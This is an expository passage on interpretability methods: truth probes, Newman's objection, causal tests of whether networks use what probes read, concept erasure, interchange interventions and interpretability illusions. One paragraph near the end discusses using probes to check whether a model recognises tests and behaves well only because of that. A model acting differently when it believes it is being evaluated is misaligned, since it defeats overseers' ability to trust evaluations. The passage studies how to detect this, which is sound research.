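The experiments showed that training does find such probes. Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, varying only the probes' random starting weights. The method classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding them reduced its accuracy on the reviews to 50%, which is chance. A substantial number of the 50 probes identified the random word with 100% accuracy instead. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was less affected, though some of its probes also identified the random word.

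Random words are unlikely to appear at the end of questions in practice, so another experiment used an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert with whom everyone agrees, then gave her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. In the instruction-trained T5, this required repeating her view several times. But these probes may not represent anybody's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a feature checking whether Alice's word matches the final word of the text would give the same results.

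In a third experiment, Alice never stated an opinion about the text in question. In earlier answers, she had given the right topic except when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the Chinchilla probes then gave her wrong answer on texts about companies, while the probes did relatively well on other topics. This pattern is better evidence that a probe can follow a character's viewpoint, though simpler methods mostly still gave the right topic. Farquhar and colleagues also looked for probes for the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, but found only inconsistent and inaccurate ones, which they say could be due to a bug or a weak model.

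The method's original success is also weak evidence that the negation rule led it to truth. Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with principal component analysis, which here finds the direction along which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. Principal component analysis has no term for the negation rule, yet the two methods agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. Part of the reason may be that the contrast pairs already supply the rule. A linear score computed from the difference between two activations changes sign when they swap places, so every direction obeys the rule, and the rule hardly narrows the search.

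A richer set of axioms would exclude many of these features. The random word attached to "A and B" has no fixed relation to the words attached to A and to B, so a probe that tracks these words would soon break the rule for "and". Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to avoid such trivial distractors. They are less hopeful about avoiding features that represent the beliefs of other people or characters, because those beliefs can obey the same axioms as the model's own knowledge.

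### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman made a similar point about physics almost a century earlier. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the parts of the world that nobody perceives. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. For example, a group of acquaintances has the same structure as a diagram in which each dot represents a person and each line joins two people who know each other.

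Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that knowledge of structure is almost empty if the relation can be anything. Suppose four people sit in a circle and each knows only their two neighbours. Any four coins can have the same structure. If we label them 1 to 4, we can define a relation that holds between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1, and between no others. So if we know only that some relation gives the coins this structure, we know only that there are four of them. Russell conceded in a letter that his statements had been "either false or trivial" (reprinted in part in Demopoulos and Friedman, *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*).

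The same objection applies to the claim that some function of a network's activations satisfies the axioms for truth. If different sentences always produce different activations, such a function exists for each of the eight assignments, whatever the network has learned. Demopoulos and Friedman show that fixing some of the terms in advance helps only partly. If a theory's observational terms keep their meanings and its theoretical terms may refer to anything, the theory is true whenever it is consistent, its observational predictions are correct and the world contains the right number of objects. For a truth probe, the labelled sentences correspond to the observations. The axioms constrain the remaining scores no more than before, except where those scores follow logically from the labels.

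Some claims about structure are informative, however. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017) distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations fit the theory, which amounts to a claim about the number of objects. On the second, we know the structure of the relations that actually hold, which is a great deal to know. Similarly, if a probe chosen before the test gives coherent scores to new sentences, the result is informative because the probe could easily have failed. But the result doesn't show which coherent assignment the probe follows.

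### Natural properties

Newman anticipated the reply that only genuine relations should count, not those made up by listing pairs. Suppose that four events are named a, α, β and γ, and that we want a relation that connects a with each of the others but none of the others with one another. "Has a name from a different alphabet" is such a relation, and although it is unimportant, it is not just a list of pairs. But Newman saw no way to rank relations by importance when we know only what they connect, and he thought it absurd to make importance a basic quality of the world. In the same year, Rudolf Carnap proposed something close to that by restricting the choice to "natural" relations that people can experience and treating this restriction as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman.

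David Lewis defended a restriction of this kind in the 1980s, in reply to an argument by Hilary Putnam that Demopoulos and Friedman compare to Newman's. Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Being an electron, for example, is more natural than being either an electron or a cow. On his view, a term refers to the most natural candidate that fits the theory reasonably well. Putnam objected that the reference of the word "natural" also needs fixing. Lewis replied that the candidates must actually be natural, regardless of how anyone interprets the word.

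This would exclude first words and random labels as meanings of "true". It is less useful for finding truth in a language model, because a property can be natural without being what the model computes. The beliefs of a web page's author may help a model predict the page's next word more than the truth would.

### Features the network has learned

Hänni considers only features that the network has learned, which avoids the need for an objective ranking of properties. This is an improvement because most functions that satisfy the axioms are useless for predicting text.

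The restriction only works if there is a definite set of learned features, and Hänni admits to having no precise definition of such a set. Probably not every network has a unique one. Imagine a layer that separates recipes into hot sweet, hot savoury, cold sweet and cold savoury dishes. One could describe it as having two features, temperature and sweetness, or four features, one for each kind of dish. Both descriptions may predict the network's behaviour equally well, but they differ on whether "hot or sweet, but not both" is a simple feature. With four features, it is the sum of the hot savoury and cold sweet features, whereas with two, no linear probe can compute it. The same kind of combination let the probes detect "Banana" and "Shed" while obeying the negation rule, so whether the restriction excludes those probes may depend on how one describes the network.

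Even a definite list of a model's features might include many that resemble truth. In *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, Huben (2022) doubts Burns's suggestion that advanced models would have only about three: what humans believe, what an aligned superhuman system would believe, and what a misaligned one would believe. A model good at role-play might have hundreds, one for each political or religious outlook it can imitate. The axioms for preferences have the same problem, since the expected value of any quantity satisfies them, not just expected winnings.

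A few hundred candidates may not be a serious problem if somebody can list them. Each label can rule out up to half of the candidates, so nine well-chosen labels could in principle single out one of 300, because 2⁹ = 512. But the labels must be for questions on which the candidates disagree, and those may be questions that nobody can answer. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a model that also represents the beliefs of an agent almost identical to itself but wrong about the one point under investigation. Only a label for that point could distinguish the agent's beliefs from the model's, and anyone who had that label would not need the probe. Farquhar and colleagues did not show that any current model contains such a feature. They say they would substantially change their minds if somebody showed that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it attributes to others.

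### A sentence about the probe's own score

So far, too many assignments have satisfied the axioms, but for some sentences no assignment does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) discusses sentences such as "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, it follows that it isn't, and if it isn't, it follows that it is. The contradiction depends on the T-schema, the principle that "snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence.

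One can write a similar sentence about a probe. Suppose a truth probe classifies a sentence as true if its score is at least 0.5 and as false otherwise, and consider

L: "The probe scores this sentence below 0.5."

If the probe gives L a score of 0.7, it classifies L as true, but L is false because 0.7 is not below 0.5. If it gives L a score of 0.2, it classifies L as false, but L is true. The probe is wrong either way, however good its training data and however much information the network encodes. The same problem can arise without the words "this sentence", for example if the seventh line of a test file reads "The probe scores the seventh line of this file below 0.5."

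L is not paradoxical, because the probe gives it a definite score and anyone who runs the probe can find out whether L is true. But the probe cannot classify L correctly. Adding a third category for sentences that are neither true nor false does not solve the problem. If the probe puts the sentence "The probe does not classify this sentence as true" in that category, the sentence is true and the probe has misclassified it.

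A coherence test should therefore leave out sentences about the probe's own scores, or at least not require the T-schema to hold for them. A separate probe could classify L correctly, because L is only about the original probe, but someone could then write a similar sentence about the new probe.

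## Whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe can track a concept perfectly and still read something that has no effect on the network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a tiny network that adds three digits, x, y and z. One hidden unit computes x + y, another computes x + y + z, and a third copies z, but the output depends only on the unit for the full total. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the unit for x + y makes no errors, and its score doesn't change when z changes. Yet setting that unit to 100 would leave the output at 6.

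On a causal account, a probe reads one of the network's own concepts only if changing what the probe reads changes the network's behaviour in the way the concept predicts. A change in behaviour alone is not enough, since almost any large change to an activation will cause one. In Jayabahu's game, for example, a model reports a secret bit truthfully to allies and gives rivals the opposite value. If a probe reads the true bit, changing the value it reads from 0 to 1 should change the answer to an ally from 0 to 1 and the answer to a rival from 1 to 0. If the probe reads the prescribed answer, the same change should move both answers from 0 to 1.

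### Harding's definition of use

Harding holds that a network uses information about a property if removing that information, and nothing else, makes the output worse. For a single activation, Harding counts information as removed when the entropy of a probe's output, which measures the probe's uncertainty, rises. For example, if an intervention lowers the probability a probe gives to "singular" from 0.95 to 0.6, the entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.97 bits, so the intervention has removed information about grammatical number, as measured by that probe.

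Let the intervention turn an activation h into a(h). To remove a property Z and nothing else, it must meet two conditions:

- Ablate condition: H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every successful probe g for Z that could plausibly resemble the way later layers read Z.
- Control condition: KL(g(h)‖g(a(h))) ≈ 0 for every such probe g for any other property, so that the readings of other properties stay nearly the same.

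The network uses the information about Z for a task on a given input if and only if an intervention that meets both conditions makes its output on that input worse by the task's standard.

The ablate condition covers every plausible probe because nobody knows how the later layers decode an activation. If the network stores a noun's grammatical number twice and an intervention deletes one copy, a probe that reads that copy becomes uncertain while the output stays the same. A researcher who checked only that probe would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use grammatical number.

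Harding illustrates why the control condition matters with the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us". BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". One hypothesis is that it represents the number of each noun, along with the grammatical structure that makes "man" the subject. If so, removing the information about number should leave BERT with no preference between the two verbs. But if the intervention also damages the grammatical structure, BERT might lose its preference because it no longer represents which noun is the subject, even though it still represents one noun as singular and the other as plural. A probe for grammatical structure, run before and after the intervention, could reveal this damage.

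Nobody can train every plausible probe or list every other property, so Harding suggests training a sample of several probes for each property, keeping the change to the activation small, and comparing how much it disturbs other properties with how much random changes of the same size disturb them. When two properties are so correlated that no intervention separates them, there may be no fact about which one the network represents.

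Harding's definition counts a network as using information only if erasing it makes the output worse, so it leaves out causal dependence that harms the output. Suppose a network predicts people's occupations partly from their gender. Erasing gender may improve its predictions for female surgeons. Those predictions depended on gender, but the definition would not count that dependence as use on these inputs.

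### Erasing a concept

One way to approximate such an intervention is to delete every direction from which a linear probe can read the concept. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, train a linear probe with weights w and replace each activation h with

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

This makes w·h′ zero for every input. For example, if h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), then w·h is 4 and w·w is 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − (4/2)(1, 1) = (1, −1) and w·h′ = 1 − 1 = 0. They then train another probe on the altered activations, delete its direction too, and continue until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common label by more than a percentage point. Kumar and colleagues later criticised this repeated deletion for also removing correlated concepts.

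Elazar and colleagues applied it to BERT's last layer, let the network finish its computation, and counted how often BERT still predicted the right word. The word was visible in the input, and BERT got about 94% right without the intervention. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property erased | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Words right after erasure (%) | Words right after random deletion (%) |
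|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes read phrase boundaries well, but erasing them did no harm at this layer. Erasing part of speech did far more harm than deleting random directions. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tried, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the property's importance, though six properties are too few to conclude much. The method breaks down for the sixth property, the grammatical relation between words. Erasing it required deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting random directions was nearly as destructive.

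The kind of error BERT made is better evidence than the size of the drop. In a further experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict. After they erased part of speech, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". At 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times afterwards. A network that had lost the information about what kind of word belonged in a gap would make this kind of mistake.

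Elazar and colleagues tested whether the missing tags explained the damage by giving the network the correct tags as an additional input and retraining its final step. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for the 12-tag version. This shows the tags are enough to make up for the loss, but as they acknowledge, a retrained network may also learn to work around other damage.

The deletion also removes only what a linear probe can read. Harding notes that a nonlinear probe can still recover the property afterwards, so the method may fail even the ablate condition. BERT's later layers can recover it too. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 part-of-speech tags from any of the first seven layers, with the words visible, the accuracy of new probes on the layers above fell by only 6 to 13 points. If the output stayed the same after such an erasure, that would be poor evidence that the network does not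 use part of speech.

### Setting a concept to another value

Researchers can also change the subject's number from singular to plural instead of erasing it. AlterRep does this with the same linear probes as the repeated deletion, but moves the activation across their boundaries instead of onto them. Gradient-based methods train a nonlinear probe and adjust the activation to make the probe output the desired value, changing each entry by no more than a fixed amount.

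Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared these methods with erasure. They used Wikipedia sentences like "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock". The aim was to intervene on the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") without affecting the number of the other noun ("keys"), which comes just before the gap. The researchers trained one set of probes to carry out the interventions and a second set, on separate sentences, to evaluate the results. In the second set's training data, the two nouns' numbers were independent, so that these probes would not learn to infer one from the other.

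Completeness measures how fully an intervention changes its target. If the aim is "plural" and the judge afterwards gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. For erasure, the aim is a probability of 0.5 for each option. If the judge gives "plural" 0.8 instead, it is off by 0.3 out of a possible 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4.

Intervention selectivity measures how little the other property changes. If the judge for "keys" goes from 0.9 to 0.6, it has changed by 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so intervention selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67. An intervention that changes nothing would score 1 on selectivity but fail on completeness. Canby and colleagues therefore take the harmonic mean of the two, which is low when either is low, and call it reliability. With completeness of 0.9 and selectivity of 0.67, reliability is 0.77.

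The table shows the results in BERT's final layer, with the strength of each method set to maximise its reliability.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Intervention selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | sets a value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | sets a value, gradient-based | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | sets a value, gradient-based | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | sets a value, gradient-based | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
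| INLP (repeated deletion) | erases, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Turning up any method's strength setting far enough always lowered intervention selectivity. The gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12, but no method was reliable in every layer.

BERT normally chose the right verb form in 98.6% of these sentences. After AlterRep, it chose the wrong one almost every time at most intervention strengths. This should happen if BERT takes the verb's number from the subject's and the intervention has changed the subject's number. If the intervention had only damaged the activation, BERT's choices should have been closer to guessing.

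AlterRep and the repeated deletion use the same probes, so the probes can't explain why AlterRep had a completeness of 1.00 and the deletion only 0.33. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is erasure itself. Setting "boy" to plural has a natural counterpart in the input, which is the same sentence with "boys". No English sentence has a subject like "boy" with its number removed, so the erased activation is unlike anything the network or the judges were trained on. The low score may mean that information about number remained, or that a judge made a confident prediction from an activation that contained none. BERT's later layers receive the same unfamiliar activation, so their response to it is also hard to interpret.

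These figures come from one model and one task, with one property to protect. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* has since applied the same three measures to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M and proposed a new way to set values.

On most of the agreement tests, *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness and the highest reliability for the new method.

### An erasure that left the concept readable

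Incomplete erasure may also explain why five vision models failed a causal test after passing several others. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) derived four tests from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts. Their pictures belonged to 18 invented classes, each combining a layout, a shape and a type of outline. A "dax", for example, has smooth ovals arranged horizontally.

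The models did well on three of the tests. They named about 98% of the pictures correctly, even when the pictures differed only in the relevant features. Probes for a feature such as layout also worked on classes left out of their training. Their accuracy was around 75% when they were trained on only one class for each layout, and higher when they were trained on several. Erasing the layout mostly left the shape and outline readable.

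In the causal test, Lovering and Pavlick erased the layout to see whether a classifier would confuse a dax with a class that differs only in layout. There are three layouts, so if the erasure worked, the classifier should get the layout right a third of the time. For all five models, its accuracy stayed far above that. They had used one round of the repeated deletion, and further rounds damaged everything, including the features they wanted to keep.

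Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the classifier may rely on a separate representation of the whole combination, or that the erasure failed. By Harding's standard it did fail, because at least one decoder, the linear classifier that names the pictures, could still tell the layouts apart. The result therefore doesn't show that the layout representation is unused. For the three pretrained models, the test also doesn't show what the network does with the direction that the probe found, because Lovering and Pavlick trained the naming classifier themselves on the frozen network's output. It shows only whether that added classifier relies on the direction.

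### Copying an activation from another input

An interchange intervention avoids unnatural activations by taking the new value from a real input. The researcher first states a high-level causal model, a hypothesis about which concepts a network computes and how they determine its output. For a network that adds three digits, Geiger and colleagues consider the hypothesis that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. They also guess where the network represents S.

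To test this, one runs the network on (4, 5, 6), stores the activation at that location, and then runs the network on (1, 2, 3) with the stored activation in place of the original. In the high-level model, S becomes 4 + 5 = 9 while z is still 3, so the output should be 12. Other hypotheses about the location predict other outputs:

| What the location holds | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| x + y | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
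| x only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| the final total | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |
| nothing that affects the output | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

The idle unit from the start of the section would give 6, although a probe reads x + y from it without error.

One swap could succeed by luck, but the hypothesis requires the network to match the high-level model on every ordered pair of inputs. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million such pairs. Some pairs also test whether z affects what the location stores. Copying from (4, 5, 0) instead of (4, 5, 6) should still give 12, because S doesn't depend on z. If the swaps for S and for z always match, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that every intervention on the model has a counterpart in the network with the same effect. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*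 (2023) gives the general definition, which covers every input and every intervention. Trained networks rarely match perfectly, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures approximate success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

A concept may take up only part of an activation, and then a full swap copies too much. To test a linear probe with weights w, one can copy only the part that the probe reads:

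h′ = h + ((w·h₂ − w·h) / w·w) w

Here h is the original activation and h₂ is the activation from the other input. With h = (3, 1), w = (1, 1) and w·h₂ = −2, the new activation is (3, 1) − 3(1, 1) = (0, −2). The probe's weighted sum is now −2, the same as for the other input, and the difference between the activation's two entries is still 2.

Harding points out that a swap also copies any mistake the network made on the other input, such as taking a plural subject for a singular one. It is also hard to find pairs of inputs that differ in only one property, such as "The man with the children" and "The men with the children", for concepts less clear-cut than grammatical number.

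### Readable in many places, used in few

Geiger and colleagues also tried interchange interventions on a BERT model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In their high-level model, one intermediate step computes the relation between the object nouns of the two sentences, with any adjectives, such as "odd idea" and "idea". Probes could read this relation from nearly every location they tested, and correcting for control-task selectivity made no real difference. Swapping activations had the predicted effect at only a few locations, and even at the best one, in the fourth layer, the high-level model held for only some of the examples.

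Later work has repeatedly found the same gap. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies networks that process nested brackets, where the correct closing bracket depends on the most recent one still open. Probes could read that bracket, the depth of nesting and a measure of distance. Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect, while blocking attention to the most recent open bracket ruined performance. Blocking attention and deleting a direction are different interventions, so the comparison is not quite fair, but the results fit what the task requires.

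*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text, a probe on the whole activation performed at its maximum at every layer, while interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. The gap between what a probe reads and what the network uses can also vary between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear methods recovered hierarchical relations from all four models it tested, but that in Qwen3 14B the same directions only weakly controlled the predicted words.

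*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a truth probe's direction down into the features of a sparse autoencoder. Features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and how active they were changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as features chosen for alignment alone. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to which parts of its direction affect the model's behaviour.

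### Checking every step of an explanation

An interchange test compares final outputs, so an explanation could pass while misdescribing what happens in between. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose axioms that check the intermediate steps too. They use one function to read symbols from an activation, as a probe does, and another to write symbols back as an activation. An explanation is valid with error rate ε if each of the following holds on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

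1. After any number of steps, the symbols read from the network match those that the explanation computes from the input.
2. Each single step of the explanation, given the symbols read from the network, produces the symbols read one step later.
3. Replacing the network's first steps, up to any point, with the explanation's steps leaves the final output unchanged.
4. Replacing any single step leaves the final output unchanged.

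Errors can build up from step to step, which is why the axioms test both single steps and sequences.

Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a small transformer they had trained to solve 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes a formula such as "(A or B) and (B or not C)" true. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network classified 99.8% of them correctly. According to their explanation, the first block groups the symbols into clauses, and the second tests assignments using 34 hidden units, each of which responds to formulas that certain assignments satisfy. The network answers "satisfiable" if any of these units is active.

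The clauses read from the first block were right for every test formula, ignoring the order within a clause. Replacing the block with the explanation's version changed about 4% of the final answers. Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the hidden units. One lists the assignments that activate each unit. The other uses decision trees, which also allow an assignment to make a unit less active.

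| Description of the hidden units | Formulas where it gets the units wrong (%) | Final answers changed by the replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of assignments | 30.9 | 0.3 |
| Decision trees | 18.2 | 1.3 |

The lists describe the units less accurately than the decision trees do but preserve the final answers better, so anyone who looked only at outputs would choose the worse description of what the network computes. The low rates of changed answers also depend on how the symbols are written back. Palumbo and colleagues counted a unit as active above 0.5 but set active units to 2. Without this boost, the replacement changed 13.5% of answers with the lists and 24.9% with the decision trees.

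The first two axioms depend just as much on what counts as a match. Palumbo and colleagues also tested an existing explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. One step of the explanation matched the network on every test input when they treated two internal states as equal if they had the same later effects. When they instead compared the values after rounding them to one decimal place, the error rate was 100%.

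### What the direction is computed from

A direction can affect the output in the right way even if the network computes it from the wrong evidence. Suppose a network infers "surgeon" from the word "he" and then uses this to write about operating theatres. Setting the direction to "nurse" would change the text as expected, so the direction would pass a causal test on the output even though the network had computed it from gender.

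Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trace where a probe's score comes from. They replace part of each layer with a transcoder, which approximates it using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They can then trace how much each feature contributes to the probe's score, whereas earlier work traced contributions to the score of the next token. They studied probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly in Gemma-2-2B.

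Several of the features behind the scores had little to do with the concept's label. For sentiment, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was about equally active on positive and negative text, so it seems to detect the kind of text. Another responds to superlatives, even inside proper names. For reasoning, one feature appeared for 71 prompts but for none of the simple recall prompts. It responds to choices such as "formal or casual", so it probably detects the form of the question. Two features that respond to insults and slurs accounted for much of the toxicity score, although the training data paired texts so that keywords alone would not be enough to identify toxicity.

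One of the main features for truthfulness responds to names of cities and countries. Palit and colleagues describe it as a detector of falsehoods, because false statements in the data include ones like "The Capital of France is Berlin". But a network has to represent the names before it can compute whether they match, so the feature could equally be an early step in a proper computation of truth. To decide, one would have to check whether the probe's score changes when the same names are paired correctly in some statements and incorrectly in others.

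Palit and colleagues then removed features and recorded the effect on the probe's score and on the most likely next token. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed (%) | Truth score | Next token changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0 | 41.9 | 0 |
| Those that contribute only to the probe's score | 41.3 | 0 | 29.8 | 25 |
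| Those that contribute only to the next token | 101.8 | 100 | 41.8 | 100 |
| Those that contribute to both | 36.5 | 38 | 2.9 | 67 |

They conclude that knowing and saying rely on distinct circuits. The toxicity figures fit this fairly well, but the truth figures do not. Nearly all of the truth score depended on features that also contribute to the next token, and removing these changed the token in two thirds of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features that contribute only to the truth probe left the probe's score unchanged. Sorting the features by what they contribute to also makes some separation inevitable. The transcoder is an approximation, so a feature it misses cannot appear in the trace.

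### Concepts that are represented but idle

A network might represent a concept that has no bearing on its current task, just as a person doing arithmetic still knows the capital of France. It would be odd to say that the network loses the concept until a relevant question comes up. The toxicity result could be a case of this. For example, a model might predict "removed" after a prompt that quotes an abusive message and continues with "The platform...". Even if intervening on toxicity doesn't change that prediction, the concept could still affect a later sentence or the model's response to a request to moderate the message.

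Elazar and colleagues provide a clearer example. Erasing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did not lower its accuracy when the words were visible. When they hid the word to be predicted and erased the information from the middle layers, accuracy fell slightly. The first result was correct, but it applied to one layer and one task.

Harding's definition allows for this because it defines use relative to a task and an input. As a result, a negative result shows little about the network in general. Counting a concept as used if it might matter on some task would be no better, since no experiment could refute that. A reasonable compromise is to name, before the experiment, a task on which the concept ought to matter. For example, a truth direction should affect answers to factual questions, and if it doesn't, calling it the network's concept of truth becomes hard to defend.

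Even on a well-chosen task, an unchanged output is informative only if the intervention worked. The researcher needs separate probes to confirm that the concept's value really changed, as in the experiments of Canby and colleagues. Harding adds that a backup mechanism in later layers may cancel the effect, and suggests looking at how the intervention changes the prediction at each following layer as well as at the end. (A changed output needs checking too, because an intervention can produce the predicted change for the wrong reason.)

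Whether the model uses the information a probe reads matters more for some claims than for others. If researchers want to know whether a model can tell a test from real use, a probe that tracks the difference may be enough, even if the model doesn't use that information on the prompts they tried. If they claim that the model behaved well because it recognised the test, they have to change the activations the probe reads and see whether the behaviour changes.

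## When an intervention works for the wrong reason

A probe can read a number from a network without error, and changing that number can change the output exactly as predicted, even if the network never uses what the probe reads. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand.

Their network takes a number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. The first hidden value doesn't affect the output, because its weight is 0. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is 0 for every input. Only the third carries x to the output.

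A probe with weights w = (1, 1, 0) computes h₁ + h₂ = x + 0, so it always reads x correctly. To test it causally, we run the network on 1 and on 5 and copy the probe's reading from the second run into the first. This adds (5 − 1)/2 = 2 times w to the activation, which changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is now 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, as it would be if the network used the probe's direction to store x. But the third value, which normally carries x to the output, is still 1. The patch worked by setting the second value to 2, which no input does.

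Makelov and colleagues call the first value's direction disconnected and the second's dormant. Neither can produce this result alone, because patching the first value changes nothing downstream and patching the second replaces 0 with 0. In the mixed direction, the disconnected part differs between inputs, so it determines how far the patch moves the activation, and the dormant part turns that movement into a change in the output. Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion.

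### The same pattern in GPT-2

GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, can identify who receives something. When a sentence about Mary and John going shopping breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that attention heads, which move information between tokens, signal in layers 7 and 8 whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8, which processes each token separately, made no significant contribution, so Makelov and colleagues looked for an illusory direction there.

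They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying the activation along it from one input to another changes the output as a high-level causal model predicts. They trained one direction inside the MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total of every component's output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's average preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name.

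| Patch | Inside the MLP (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Only the part of that direction that later weights read | 13.5 | 127.5 |

In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects. In the MLP, patching the learned direction removes almost half of the preference, but patching the whole activation, which includes that direction, slightly increases it. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminates most of its effect. Such parts are easy to find in an MLP. This one has 3,072 hidden values, which the next weights map to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output.

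The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates, so memorised names do not explain the result. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They expect similar directions in every MLP between two components that communicate a feature.

They found the pattern again in GPT2-XL, where patching a single direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They also showed that such patches are closely related to a popular method of editing facts by changing a layer's weights. This may explain why other researchers found that the method works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

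### The reply, and what is still in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that the test for illusions also flags good directions. In the small network, the good direction is (0, 0, 1), which picks out the value that really carries x. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output responds only to movement along that vector, and the part of (0, 0, 1) that lies along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patch from 5 into 1 using only this part, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the good direction loses 80% of its effect.

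This figure depends on leaving the part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patches for directions of length 1, and rescaling the part to that length changes the activation to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it removes the loss. The test still doesn't help in this network, because the illusory direction (1, 1, 0) also passes it. Its connected part also points along (0, 2, 1), the only direction that can affect the network's single output. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their small example, since a rotation of the hidden values makes the illusory direction play the role of the good one.

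Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next weights' output. A direction that includes some of this variation is a fact about the network's geometry, and they think methods should be able to find it. They also doubt that the MLP result is important, because the patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. But the model's preference for the correct name can fall by about 50% without changing any predictions, for example if the probability of that name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component seldom determines the answer alone, so a consistent shift of that size is significant.

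The reply is strongest on the factual experiments. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction only had to reproduce the other prompt's answer. That objection does not apply to the name experiment, which used new names and templates in testing.

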